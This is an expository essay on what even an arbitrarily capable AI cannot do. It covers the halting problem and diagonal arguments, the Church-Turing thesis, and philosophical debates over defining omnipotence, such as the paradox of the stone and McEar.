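# The logical and computational limits of an arbitrarily capable AI

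## What counts as a limit on an agent

Some tasks are impossible for any agent, however intelligent, while others only sound impossible. Logicians, computer scientists and theologians have all worked on telling the two apart. Their findings apply to the "arbitrarily capable agent" that recurs in writing about artificial intelligence, which has no upper bound on its intelligence, time or memory. Even this agent could not do everything, and some of the reasons are much stronger than others.

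### Two requests that look alike

Determining whether a particular computer program stops is a different task from finding a method that determines this for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such general method exists, but his proof does not apply to the question about a single program.

A program is a finite list of exact instructions, and its input is the data it receives at the start. Some programs finish. Others run for ever, because they go round in a loop or search for something that does not exist. Take a program that works through the even numbers from 4 upwards, tests whether each is the sum of two primes, and stops at the first one that is not. A beginner could write it. Whether it ever stops is another matter, since it stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, an old and famous guess about prime numbers, is false. The bbchallenge wiki's *Cryptids*, a public list of small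 programs whose fate hangs on a hard mathematical problem, includes a version of this search that fits on a Turing machine with 25 states. (A Turing machine is a bare model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape; its states are, roughly, the lines of its rule book.)

Mathematicians sometimes answer questions of this sort. In a 1965 doctoral dissertation, James Randels described a machine that would stop only if Fermat's Last Theorem was false. Nobody could tell whether it would stop until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem 29 years later, which showed that the machine never stops.

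The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how the primes are distributed, was also settled more recently. Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, reported a 744-state Turing machine, built with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear, that halts only if the hypothesis is false. *The Riemann Hypothesis in Computer Science* (Matiyasevich, 2018) restated the hypothesis as the claim that a particular machine with 128 instructions never halts. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis, written for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both machines therefore run for ever, but there is still no method that can decide whether any given program halts, because such a method is impossible.

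What separates the two requests is the order of two phrases:

- For every program, there is a method that says correctly whether it stops. (In symbols, ∀p ∃M.)
- There is a method that, for every program, says correctly whether it stops. (∃M ∀p.)

The fact that every lock has a key that opens it doesn't mean that one key opens every lock. Logicians call "for every" and "there is" quantifiers, and swapping their order here turns a true statement into a false one.

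One single-line program can always print "yes", and another can always print "no". One of the two correctly answers whether the Goldbach search ever halts. Poonen (2012) concludes in *Undecidable problems* that a single yes-or-no question can never be undecidable in Turing's sense, because some algorithm outputs the correct answer "even if one might not know *which* algorithm it is". This is a fair reading of what Turing's theorem covers, even if it looks like a cheat, and it shows that the theorem has little to do with anyone's ignorance about a particular case.

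The trick extends to any finite list of programs. With three programs there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible tables of answers, one of which is right. A program that contains that table answers all three questions. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a paper on quantum physics, gives the general argument that a problem with ν cases has 2^ν possible tables, one of which is correct, so only a problem with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. A correct table therefore exists even for all programs under a million characters, though trying to find it may well be hopeless.

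Turing's theorem therefore does not show that a superintelligence could never find out whether the Goldbach search stops, though that might be true for some other reason. Mathematicians also call a single statement undecidable when neither it nor its denial follows from a given set of axioms. Poonen's example is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms do not settle. But this kind of undecidability is relative to the axioms, so a reasoner with good grounds for accepting further axioms might be able to determine whether the statement is true.

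### Programs and what they can compute

A family of questions is computable if a single program can take any question in the family as input and always finish with the right answer. The input can be an equation, a map, another program or anything else that can be written as a finite string of 0s and 1s.

It is hard to tell from how a problem looks whether it is computable. For example, a finite list of square matrices of integers can be multiplied together in any order, with repeats allowed. Several mathematicians proved in the 1970s that a program can determine, for any such list, whether there are only finitely many different products. But no program can determine for every list whether one of the products is the matrix of all zeros, even when the matrices are only three by three.

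All this presupposes an exact definition of a program, which did not exist before the 1930s. Logicians had only the informal notion of an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions and produces its result in finitely many steps, and a person can carry it out with only paper and pencil and without insight. Turing replaced this notion with the Turing machine. Alonzo Church independently proposed a definition that looked quite different but turned out to pick out the same functions.

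The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions capture every effective method. It is a thesis and not a theorem because "effective method" is an informal idea. The logician Emil Post complained at the time that Church had disguised a working hypothesis as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Kurt Gödel found Church's version thoroughly unsatisfactory and accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's. Post had a point that the thesis is a hypothesis. But it is about as secure as an unproved claim can be, because nobody has since produced a step-by-step method that a Turing machine cannot carry out.

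A deterministic program takes the same steps every time it starts from the same input. The programs in Turing's theorem are all deterministic, yet no general method can predict whether they stop. The worst case of a method is the input, among all those of a given size, that requires the most work. Proofs that a task requires a lot of computation usually concern the worst case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, points out that approximate solutions often do well in practice with a small fraction of the computation needed in the worst case.

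### Three idealised agents

An "arbitrarily capable" agent could be a program with unlimited time and memory, a machine that obeys the laws of physics, or a mind that is not a program.

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote, and many thousands of them worked for businesses and governments. Turing modelled his machine on an idealised version of these clerks, with as much paper and time as the job takes. The machine is unlimited in the sense that it can take any finite number of steps, but it never completes an infinite number. It can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture for a trillion years, and if none exists, the search will never finish.

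More intelligence does not enlarge the range of what this agent can compute. Turing described a universal machine, a single machine that can run any program written on its tape. A cleverer program may find answers sooner or discover new methods, but a universal machine with the right instructions and enough time could compute anything that program can.

A physical machine has limits that an unlimited program does not. Signals travel no faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and a finite region with finite energy holds only so much information. Genewein and colleagues list these constraints among their reasons for holding that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Physical machines also share every limit of an unlimited program only if a program could simulate whatever physics allows. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a widely accepted conjecture,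 but they mention that the physicist Roger Penrose dissents. He has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no program could reproduce.

Another kind of agent is a mind that is not a program. Computer scientists study a simple version called an oracle, an imagined device that immediately answers a question no program can answer in general. An omniscient God would be a far more powerful example. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, also belongs here in a sense, because programs can only approximate it. Researchers use it as a theoretical ceiling for machine intelligence.

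Theorists have proposed several machines that would outdo every program, but according to *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), nobody has shown that any of them could be built. The paper attributes this to the Church-Turing thesis. That seems to me to stretch the thesis too far, because Church and Turing made a claim about rote calculation, not physics. The better reason to doubt that such machines can exist is that there is no working example.

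### What a limit can rest on

Limits differ in what it would take to overturn them.

Some limits rest on logic alone. David Hilbert's example was the task of writing down a finite binary numeral whose square is 2. No such numeral exists, so no amount of thought or time will produce one. In 1900 Hilbert maintained that every definite mathematical problem must end in either an answer or a proof that the solution is impossible, and he counted both as settling it. He does not seem to have expected an impossibility proof for his own favourite problem, which was to find a method for deciding whether any given formula of logic is provable. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote that such a method was to be expected. Church and Turing proved it impossible in 1936, and Hilbert and Ackermann dropped the sentence from the 1938 edition of their book.

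Other limits hold only if the agent is a program. Genewein and colleagues classify the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop on a given input, under "logic". That is correct for the theorem that no program solves the halting problem, which means that no agent of any kind can produce such a program. But it conflates the theorem with the separate question of whether an agent could itself give the right answer about every program. An oracle could, by definition, but an agent that is itself a program could not.

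A third group depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a problem cannot be solved quickly. Consider the task of checking whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true whatever its variables stand for. One method is to try every combination of true and false. Ten variables give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The task is therefore computable, but this method is useless at scale. Most computer scientists believe that no much faster method works on every formula, but that belief is the unproved conjecture that P differs from NP. One good algorithm could disprove a belief of this kind. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of a stronger one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

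Experiments strongly support the limits set by physics, but logic does not require them. For example, logic does not require light to have a top speed. A revised physics could change some of these limits.

Which limits apply therefore depends on which agent one has in mind:

| What the limit rests on | Program with unlimited time and memory | Machine that obeys physics | Mind that is not a program |
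|---|---|---|---|
| Logic alone | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The agent is a program | Applies | Applies if a program can simulate physics | Does not apply |
| A hardness assumption | Does not apply, since the agent can wait | Applies if the assumption is true | Depends on how the mind gets its answers |
| The laws of physics | Does not apply | Applies | Applies only if the mind is physical |

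### Why theologians asked first

Theologians considered the kind of limit in the top row of that table centuries before anyone had a theory of computation. They believed in an omnipotent being, usually understood as one of maximal power, and critics asked whether it could make a spherical cube, or a stone too massive for it to move. Theologians could not reply by appealing to ordinary limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* states the natural assumption that a supreme being could create worlds with other laws of nature, and so is not restricted by the laws of this one. Such a being would also not run short of time, and nobody supposed that it followed a mechanical procedure, so only logic could limit it.

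Philosophers now usually put the question in terms of states of affairs, which are ways things could be said to be and which either obtain or do not. Two examples are that a certain cube is red and that a certain cube has no shape. Maimonides in the twelfth century and Aquinas in the thirteenth held that it makes no sense to say that any agent, even God, has the power to make a cube with no shape. Descartes seems to have thought that God could make one.

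## Impossible tasks and the definition of omnipotence

Descartes wrote that God could have made it false that twice four is eight. He held that God freely created the truths of logic and arithmetic, and could have created different ones. Almost nobody in the Western theological tradition has agreed with him. Kenneth Pearce's article on omnipotence in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one reason:

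1. If God could make 2 × 4 equal 9, then it is possible that God makes 2 × 4 equal 9.
2. Necessarily, if God makes 2 × 4 equal 9, then 2 × 4 equals 9.
3. So if God could make 2 × 4 equal 9, it is possible that 2 × 4 equals 9.

Descartes did not accept that this is possible. But the reasoning is valid in the standard logics of possibility and necessity, so he would have to reject some widely accepted rule of those logics. Edwin Curley suggested in 1984 that Descartes may have been committed to this without saying so.

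It is also unclear how much Descartes was claiming. Schrader (1975), in *An analysis of the stone paradox*, asked whether God is still free of the truths of logic after creating them. If not, Descartes' God could once have made shapeless cubes possible but cannot make one now.

Aquinas and Maimonides denied that anyone could have the power to bring about every state of affairs, including impossible and necessary ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends their view. If an agent could bring about a shapeless cube, then a shapeless cube could exist, which is impossible. Nor can even an omnipotent being bring about a necessary truth, such as that all cubes have shapes. An agent brings something about only if it would not have happened had the agent not acted, and all cubes would have shapes whatever anyone did.

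This defence assumes that an agent has the power to do something only if it is possible that the agent does it. Many philosophers accept that principle, but Earl Conee rejected it in 1991 while defending the view that an omnipotent being has the power to do anything, even the impossible. On Conee's view, God can have the power to make a shapeless cube even if there could never be one. This blocks the argument about 2 × 4, which is an advantage over Descartes. But it leaves followers of Conee and Aquinas little to disagree about except the word "power", since both would expect the world to contain the same cubes.

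### The paradox of the stone

A "shapeless cube" is an obvious contradiction, but making a stone that one cannot lift is not. Any builder who has poured a concrete foundation has done something very similar. Yet an omnipotent being seems unable to make a stone that it cannot lift.

C. Wade Savage stated the puzzle in 1967 for any agent x, in a version that *Getting Stoned* (2020) sets out:

1. x either can or cannot create a stone that x cannot lift.
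2. If x can create such a stone, then there is at least one task that x cannot perform (lifting the stone).
3. If x cannot create such a stone, then there is at least one task that x cannot perform (creating the stone).
4. So there is at least one task that x cannot perform.
5. If x is omnipotent, then x can perform any task.
6. So x is not omnipotent.

Schrader observed that the argument applies to any omnipotent being, not only God. If it is sound, no such being could exist. The argument also does not depend on the example of a stone. In 1955, J. L. Mackie asked whether an omnipotent being could make things that it could not control, which leads to the same dilemma.

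George Mavrodes replied in 1963 that premise 3 is false. If x is omnipotent, then a stone that x cannot lift is a stone too heavy for an omnipotent being to lift, which is as contradictory as a shapeless cube. Mavrodes called creating such a stone a "pseudo-task" and said that failing to perform it implies no limit on God's power.

Harry Frankfurt replied to Mavrodes the next year in *The Logic of Omnipotence* (1964, reprinted 1998). He complained that Mavrodes had assumed, with no support except some references to Aquinas, that an omnipotent being need not be able to perform contradictory tasks. But Frankfurt thought the paradox fails even without this assumption. If God can do what is logically impossible, then God can create a stone too heavy for God to lift, and then lift it. A critic who insists that omnipotence must include the impossible cannot consistently object that this is impossible.

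Savage accused Mavrodes of begging the question, because the phrase "a stone which God cannot lift" is contradictory only if God is necessarily omnipotent, and the stone argument is meant to show that no omnipotent being could exist. Brian Bosse, who reconstructed the exchange on a theological discussion board, thought this criticism succeeds if Mavrodes was reasoning in the obvious way. On that reading, the task is contradictory because God, being omnipotent, can lift every stone, but God's omnipotence is the point in dispute.

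Savage's own solution does not assume that anyone is omnipotent. It turns on what "x cannot create a stone that x cannot lift" means. The sentence says that there is no stone that x can create and cannot lift. In other words, for any stone, if x can create it, then x can lift it:

¬∃y (y is a stone ∧ x can create y ∧ ¬ x can lift y)

is equivalent to

∀y ((y is a stone ∧ x can create y) → x can lift y).

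Suppose that x can create stones of any weight and can lift stones of any weight. Then x can lift every stone that x can create, so x cannot create a stone that x cannot lift, even though neither power is limited. The same is true of a feeble agent that can create stones of up to 10 kilograms and lift stones of up to 20, so we can infer very little from it about how powerful an agent is. Savage seems right that it is a mistake to conclude from it, as in Premise 3, that x lacks a power.

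Still, a builder can create a stone that its creator cannot lift, and an omnipotent being cannot. Pearce points out that this task is not contradictory, since people do it, even if "creating a stone an omnipotent being cannot lift" is. A teaching handout, *The paradox of the stone*, asks whether God could bring about a state of affairs in which there is a rock too large for its creator to lift. On one theory that Pearce describes, God could do so by causing somebody else to make the rock. An omnipotent agent could then bring about that state of affairs, although it could not make such a rock itself.

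Some philosophers define omnipotence by the acts an agent can perform, and others by the results it can bring about. The paradox of the stone is most damaging to definitions based on acts, because "lifting the stone one has just made" is a different feat for each agent. A description of a result can't use "one", so it must specify whose stone it is and who cannot lift it. Described this way, the task often turns out to be either contradictory or easy.

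### Agents that can limit themselves

Savage's solution leaves open whether an omnipotent agent could make itself weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two solutions to the paradox for an omnipotent agent called Jane, depending on whether she could ever stop being omnipotent.

If Jane is essentially omnipotent, she could not exist without being omnipotent. A stone that she is unable to move is then impossible, and she does not need to be able to bring about an impossible state of affairs. This is Mavrodes' reply, which assumes that omnipotence is essential to the agent. It shows that the stone is no objection to an essentially omnipotent agent, though it does not prove that such an agent is possible.

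If Jane is accidentally omnipotent, she could exist without being omnipotent. She can therefore create a very heavy stone, move it wherever she likes, and then give up enough of her power that she can no longer move it. She has brought it about first that the stone moves and later that there is a stone she cannot move.

Pearce notes that, strictly speaking, the usual argument is invalid for this reason. If Jane can create the stone, it follows only that there would be something she could not do if she created it, not that there is already something she cannot do. She might have this power, never use it, and so remain omnipotent for ever. Schrader also rejected premise 2, and remarked that other writers had assumed it to be harmlessly true. On this analysis, the argument is a problem only for an agent that is supposed to be omnipotent necessarily and at every time, which is how theologians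 have traditionally described God.

The accidentally omnipotent Jane can lock a door so that she will never be able to open it, whereas the essentially omnipotent Jane will always be able to open any lock she makes, however strong. An agent cannot have both the power to bind itself permanently and a guarantee that it will keep all its powers.

Mackie found the same structure in constitutional law. Suppose the British parliament passes a law forbidding all future parliaments to nationalise the banks or to repeal that law. If the law is valid, later parliaments lack a power that this one had. If it is invalid, this parliament lacks the power to bind its successors. Mackie distinguished unlimited authority to make ordinary laws from unlimited authority to make laws about who may make laws. Today's parliament could have both without contradiction, but parliament as an institution cannot be guaranteed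 both for all time, because a parliament with the second kind could restrict the ordinary laws that later parliaments may make.

### Why "anything logically possible" is too broad

A natural definition, once contradictions are out of the way, is that an omnipotent agent can bring about any contingent state of affairs. A contingent state of affairs is one that could obtain and could also fail to obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives six examples that count against this definition:

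| Contingent state of affairs | Why an omnipotent agent may be unable to bring it about |
|---|---|
| A raindrop fell | It is in the past, and a cause cannot come later than its effect |
| A raindrop falls at a certain time, now past | An agent could have brought it about beforehand, but nobody can now |
| Parmenides lectures for the first time | It is too late once he has lectured |
| The Amazon floods an odd number of times less than four | It is too late after the third flood |
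| A snowflake falls and no omnipotent agent ever exists | An omnipotent agent's own existence rules it out |
| Plato freely decides to write a dialogue | Only Plato can bring it about, if libertarians are right about free will |

An omnipotent agent cannot bring about the state of affairs in which a snowflake falls and no omnipotent agent exists. In a world with no omnipotent agents, a weak agent can do so just by making a snowflake fall, because the rest is already true. The encyclopedia's answer is that omnipotence is maximal power overall. One agent can be more powerful than another without being able to do everything the other can, just as one library can be larger than another without holding every book the other holds.

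The example about Plato is more controversial. Libertarians about free will hold that a free choice is one that no earlier state of the world determines. On this view, if God caused Plato to decide to write a dialogue, Plato did not decide freely. It seems to follow that even an omnipotent being cannot bring about Plato's free decision. Some philosophers argue that Plato, who is much weaker, therefore cannot bring it about either. Their argument assumes that an omnipotent agent can do whatever a weaker one can, and the snowflake example is a reason to reject that assumption.

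Leibniz thought that God's power extends to free choices. He held that God can bring about any possible world, meaning a complete way that things could be, including everybody's choices. In choosing a world in which Caesar freely decides not to cross the Rubicon, God does not change the character of anything in it, so Caesar's choice is still free. James Ross defended a similar theory in 1969. On such a theory, an omnipotent being can bring about every possible world, but it cannot bring about a world in which it never exists, so there is no possible world without it. And since it chooses everything that happens, it cannot create anything that it does not control. Philosophers who think that freedom is compatible with having one's choices determined may accept this, but libertarians do not.

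Alvin Plantinga, a libertarian about free will, allowed an omnipotent agent a less direct influence. Suppose Caesar would freely refrain from crossing the Rubicon if someone offered him a bribe of fifty talents. Brutus knows this and offers the bribe. Only Caesar can bring about his free choice directly, or "strongly actualize" it, but Brutus has "weakly actualized" it by arranging the circumstances in which Caesar would make it. God could do the same on a much larger scale, but if Caesar would not freely refrain under any circumstances, even God cannot get him to do so freely.

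The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument that statements about what someone would freely do are never true. If the bribe neither causes nor logically entails Caesar's choice, apparently nothing connects the two. This is a serious problem for Plantinga's theory, which needs a definite fact about what every free agent would do in every situation. It is much less of a problem for Brutus, who may only want the bribe to make Caesar very likely to stay at home.

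### The man who can only scratch his ear

One could try to handle all six examples by defining an agent as omnipotent if it can do everything that it is logically possible for that agent to do. God's inability to make Plato's free decision would then not count against God's omnipotence, because it is logically impossible for God to make that decision. The same goes for the snowflake, and for learning that one has never been omnipotent, which is easy for human beings but impossible for an omnipotent agent.

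This definition is much too broad. Plantinga described a being, whom Richard La Croix later named McEar, who necessarily does nothing but scratch his ear. McEar logically cannot lift a stone or open a door. Since he can scratch his ear, he can do everything that it is logically possible for him to do, so he is omnipotent under this definition.

Edward Wierenga, whose own definition has this form, replied that McEar is impossible. Anyone who can scratch his ear can also move an arm, or whatever else he scratches it with, so nobody could have the power to do only one thing. This objection to McEar is fair, but it does not save the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia replaces him with a physical agent that has a wide range of powers but could not exist without being subject to certain laws of nature. This agent is not obviously impossible. It could do everything possible for it to do, yet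 it would not be omnipotent, because it could never suspend those laws. Wierenga suggested that an omnipotent being could give any agent any power the agent lacks. But no one could give this agent the power to overrule those laws, because it could not exist with that power.

Even if McEar is impossible, he may be useful for testing definitions of omnipotence. *The All Powerful, Perfectly Good, and Free God* considers the conditional "If McEar existed, he would not be omnipotent". Logicians call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. On the usual theory, every counterpossible is trivially true, so "If 2 × 4 were 9, pigs would fly" and "If 2 × 4 were 9, pigs would not fly" are both true. Some philosophers reject this theory and think counterpossibles can be informative. If they are right, a good definition of omnipotence should explain why McEar would not be omnipotent,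 not just say that he could not exist.

La Croix concluded that omnipotence cannot be defined. He argued that every definition either conflicts with something else theologians traditionally say about God or counts someone like McEar as omnipotent.

### Three attempts at a definition

A definition of omnipotence has to specify which powers an agent needs, so describing it as infinite power is not enough. An agent that could move a feather into any of infinitely many positions would have infinitely many powers, but it would not be omnipotent if it could not move a boulder.

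Thomas Flint and Alfred Freddoso proposed in 1983 that an agent is omnipotent at a time if it can bring about, directly or indirectly, whatever anyone could bring about at that time given the same past. They made an exception for facts about what other free agents would choose, which the agent does not control. The condition of a shared past handles the cases of the raindrops and Parmenides. The definition also rules out McEar, because it measures his power against what anyone could do, not only against what he could do.

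A harder objection to Flint and Freddoso's definition compares two possible worlds with the same history up to noon. In the first, no omnipotent agent ever exists, and at noon someone makes a snowflake fall. That person brings it about that a snowflake falls and no omnipotent agent ever exists. In the second, Oscar becomes omnipotent at noon. The definition requires Oscar to be able to bring about whatever the snowflake-maker brought about, given the same past. He cannot, because he is omnipotent himself, so the definition wrongly implies that he is not omnipotent. The objection assumes that someone like Oscar is possible. A traditional theist could reply that God exists in every possible world, so the first world is impossible. Graham Oppy objects instead that the definition is too easy to satisfy, since an agent that could not itself lift a five-pound stone might still meet it by getting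 others to do the lifting.

The snowflake objection comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on omnipotence by Joshua Hoffman and Gary Rosenkrantz. They have a rival definition, so they are not neutral, though the objection looks sound if Oscar is possible. Their own idea, first published in 1980, is that omnipotence concerns only "unrestrictedly repeatable" states of affairs, which can come and go without limit. For any number n, however large, such a state of affairs could obtain in the first of n successive periods, fail to obtain in the second, obtain again in the third, and so on. Vesuvius's erupting is unrestrictedly repeatable, but Vesuvius's erupting before 1900 is not, because it cannot happen again after 1900. Roughly, an agent is omnipotent if it can bring about every unrestrictedly repeatable state of affairs that some agent could bring about. When a state of affairs has parts,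 each part must meet the same conditions.

This excludes most of the six examples without making the omnipotent agent any weaker. An agent that can make Parmenides lecture an hour from now can thereby make him lecture for the first time, if he has never lectured before. The snowflake example is excluded because its clause that there is never an omnipotent agent is not repeatable.

Plato's decision is the hard case because he could freely decide to write a dialogue, stop, and decide again as often as he liked. Hoffman and Rosenkrantz divide it into three parts: Plato decides to write a dialogue, nothing beforehand was sufficient to cause the decision, and nothing at the time is sufficient to cause it. The second part concerns the past, which nobody can bring about, so an omnipotent agent does not need to be able to bring about the decision. The definition gives libertarians the answer they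 want only if they accept that a free decision consists of these parts. A libertarian who thinks freedom is more than a missing cause might well divide it differently.

In 2012, Kenneth Pearce and Alexander Pruss instead defined omnipotence as having a will that is perfectly free and perfectly effective. Human beings, by contrast, are limited both in what they can freely choose and in their ability to carry out their choices. Perfect effectiveness means roughly that whatever an omnipotent being willed would come about, and that nothing could thwart it. This definition does not need a list of the states of affairs the being can bring about. If God could never will a shapeless cube, the absence of shapeless cubes does not show that God's will has failed.

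McEar is a good test of this definition. He never wills anything but scratching his ear, and he always succeeds. To call his will ineffective, one has to say that if he had willed to lift a stone, the stone would have stayed where it was. That is a counterpossible, a conditional with an impossible antecedent, since McEar could not have willed to lift a stone. The analysis works only if some counterpossibles are false, but on the usual theory they are all true. Pearce's *Counterpossible Dependence and the Efficacy of the Divine Will* answers two further objections. Scott Hill has objected that some of the counterpossibles the analysis requires are not true even of God. Sarah Adams has objected that perfect effectiveness would not be an intrinsic property, meaning one that a being has regardless of how other things are. Pearce replies to both that God's will grounds what God wills rather than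 causing it, so the thing willed obtains in virtue of God's willing it. This may be a good account of God, but it is harder to see what it would mean for any other agent, whose decisions presumably affect the world only through cause and effect.

Erik Wielenberg's definition, from 2000, is closer to common sense. An agent is omnipotent if a lack of power is never even part of the reason it cannot bring something about. He imagines a Hercules who is strong enough to lift stones of any weight but cannot lift one particular stone because it is too slippery to grip. This does not make Hercules weak. Wielenberg thinks God's inability to do evil similarly comes from moral perfection, not from any lack of power. McEar, however, plainly lacks power. The weakness of this definition is that Wielenberg leaves "lack of power" undefined, which is what the other definitions were meant to explain.

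### Two omnipotent agents and a feather

The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that there could not be two omnipotent agents, even if there could be one. Suppose that one omnipotent agent tries to move a feather while another tries to keep it still. Intuitively, neither would have any effect on the feather, so one lacks the power to move it and the other lacks the power to keep it still. But it is absurd to suppose that an omnipotent agent could lack such a power.

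The argument does not need a stalemate, because the two agents cannot both succeed. If the feather moves, the agent trying to hold it still has failed, and if it stays where it is, the agent trying to move it has failed.

In *Was Jesus God?* (2008), Richard Swinburne defends a view of the Trinity on which, according to the encyclopedia, the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit are three omnipotent agents. Defenders of this view need to explain what would happen if one of these agents tried to move a feather while another tried to keep it still.

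Someone who thinks two omnipotent agents could coexist might say that each has the ability to move the feather and lacks only the opportunity, because of the other agent. Hoffman and Rosenkrantz answer that power is ability plus opportunity, so an agent with tremendous abilities and no chance to use them is not omnipotent.

A more promising reply is that the contest would never take place. Swinburne's three agents are necessarily omniscient and morally perfect, so they could not disagree about any fact or about what morality requires. But morality presumably doesn't dictate what anyone does with a feather, so agents who agree about everything important might still try to do different things with one. The encyclopedia extends the point to whole worlds. If John would enjoy a mushroom pizza exactly as much as a garlic one, a world in which he eats the mushroom pizza may be just as good as one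 in which he eats the garlic pizza. Two perfect beings who wanted only the best could therefore try to bring about different worlds.

The agents' wills might be linked so that they always match, much as entangled particles have correlated properties however far apart they are. But entanglement can also guarantee that two particles have opposite properties. Hoffman and Rosenkrantz conclude that if the analogy supports omnipotent agents who necessarily agree, it equally supports omnipotent agents who necessarily conflict, and the feather argument applies to those. This is a weak reply to Swinburne, who can say that his three agents necessarily agree, though the analogy gives no reason why they should.

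One could also argue that an agent who loses such a contest may still be omnipotent, since its opponent is omnipotent too. This reply has some force, because an omnipotent agent's inability to move a feather sounds less absurd when another omnipotent agent is holding it. But the reply is not open to anyone who thinks, as Pearce and Pruss do, that nothing could thwart an omnipotent being's will. They must deny that two omnipotent beings could ever conflict. The reply suits those who require only that nobody could have more power overall, because two equally powerful agents can both meet that condition. Hoffman and Rosenkrantz accept this comparative definition but still think the feather example is decisive.

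The feather therefore does not settle whether two beings could share the title "omnipotent". It does rule out two agents who can aim at incompatible things and are each guaranteed to succeed, whatever their powers are and whatever anyone calls them. (Contests in which two equal agents try to predict each other raise further problems.)

### What carries over to other agents

Much of this applies to agents that are not divine. When someone says that an agent cannot perform a task, it matters whether the task's description is contradictory, whether only someone else could perform the task, and whether it is possible only at some times.

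Some contradictions are hard to see. A shapeless cube is obviously impossible, but "a program that solves the halting problem" still sounds like something a good engineer could write, even though Turing proved that no such program can exist. An agent that fails to write one does not lack a programming skill that a more capable agent might have.

Other tasks are coherent, but only particular agents can do them. *Getting Stoned* gives the example of truthfully saying that one is the only son of Charles and Ida. Only one person can do that, and other agents are no weaker for being unable to. Making Plato's free decision is similar if libertarians about free will are right, but a capable agent could still have a great deal of influence over that decision by offering Plato money, arguing with him, or taking away his other amusements.

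Time is the easiest thing to leave out of a claim about what an agent can do. Before Parmenides has given his first lecture, an agent may be able to arrange for him to give it the next day. Once he has given it, the agent can no longer do this, even if it has become far more powerful. An agent can also take away its own abilities, as accidentally omnipotent Jane does when she locks her door for good. In the morning, an agent may be able both to lock the door for good and to open it, but by the afternoon it may have only one of these abilities.

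## The halting problem and what it forbids

No program can solve the halting problem, even though compilers and virus scanners already answer many questions about programs. To prove this, we assume that someone has written such a program, then add a few lines of code to it to produce a contradiction.

### A program that does the reverse

Call the supposed program H. It takes the text of a program p and an input x. It always finishes, and it outputs "stops" if p would stop on x and "runs for ever" if p would not. The text of a program is itself a string of characters, so a program can be run on its own text, just as a word processor can open a file that contains its own source code. Now write this:

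```
Contrary(p):
    if H(p, p) outputs "stops":
        loop for ever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

1. If H is a program, Contrary is a program too, since it only adds a few lines to H.
2. Let c be the text of Contrary, and run Contrary on c. The first thing that happens is that H runs on (c, c), and H always finishes.
3. If H outputs "stops", Contrary loops for ever, so H was wrong.
4. If H outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops, so H was wrong.
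5. H must output one or the other, so it is wrong about this case. No program does what H was supposed to do.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare H to a library catalogue that lists whether every book will have a sequel. One author looks up their own book's entry and does the opposite of what it predicts.

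The proof does not depend on how H works, so it holds even if H contains all of mathematics, or a superintelligence, and runs for a billion years before answering. As Zhang (2026) puts it in *What AI Cannot Solve*, more computing power cannot remove the contradiction.

Running a program for long enough will confirm that it stops, if it does. But no amount of waiting distinguishes a program that never stops from one that is merely slow. A real halting checker can therefore be right whenever it answers, but only if it sometimes gives no answer. If H is such a checker, it never answers about Contrary, because either answer would be wrong, and Contrary waits for it forever. Anyone who knows that H never answers wrongly can work out that Contrary never stops. An engineer could add that answer to H, but the improved version would fail to answer about a new Contrary built from it.

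### The diagonal argument

The same proof can be drawn as a table. List all programs in order, give each one the texts of all the programs as inputs, and record what happens. The entries here are invented:

| | Text of program 1 | Text of program 2 | Text of program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **stops** | runs for ever | stops |
| Program 2 | runs for ever | **runs for ever** | stops |
| Program 3 | stops | stops | **stops** |
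| Contrary | runs for ever | stops | runs for ever |

Contrary reverses the entries in bold, which lie on the table's diagonal. It differs from program 1 in the first column, from program 2 in the second, and so on, so it cannot be on the list. But the list contains every program, so Contrary cannot exist. Georg Cantor used the same pattern in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A diagonal argument is any proof that uses a proposed method to build a case on which that method fails.

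William Lawvere proved a general form of the diagonal argument in 1969, and Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) trace most of the known limits on deduction back to his theorem in *Impossibility Results in AI*. Let f(a, x) be the outcome when the a-th behaviour on a list meets input x, and suppose the list is complete, meaning that it includes every rule assigning an outcome to each input. Let t be any transformation from outcomes to outcomes. The rule "on input x, give t(f(x, x))" must be on the list, say in place a. So f(a, x) = t(f(x, x)) for every x, and setting x to a gives f(a, a) = t(f(a, a)). The outcome f(a, a) is therefore a fixed point of t, meaning that t leaves it unchanged. A complete list would thus force every transformation to have a fixed point. "Not" swaps yes and no, so it has no fixed point, and no list of yes-or-no behaviours can be complete. A complete list of programs does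 exist, because a program may also give no answer, and "not" leaves that outcome unchanged. A programming language that can express every method must therefore include programs that never finish.

### Other questions with no general method

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, it can be used to prove that others are too. If a program that solved problem B could be turned into one that solved the halting problem, then no program solves B.

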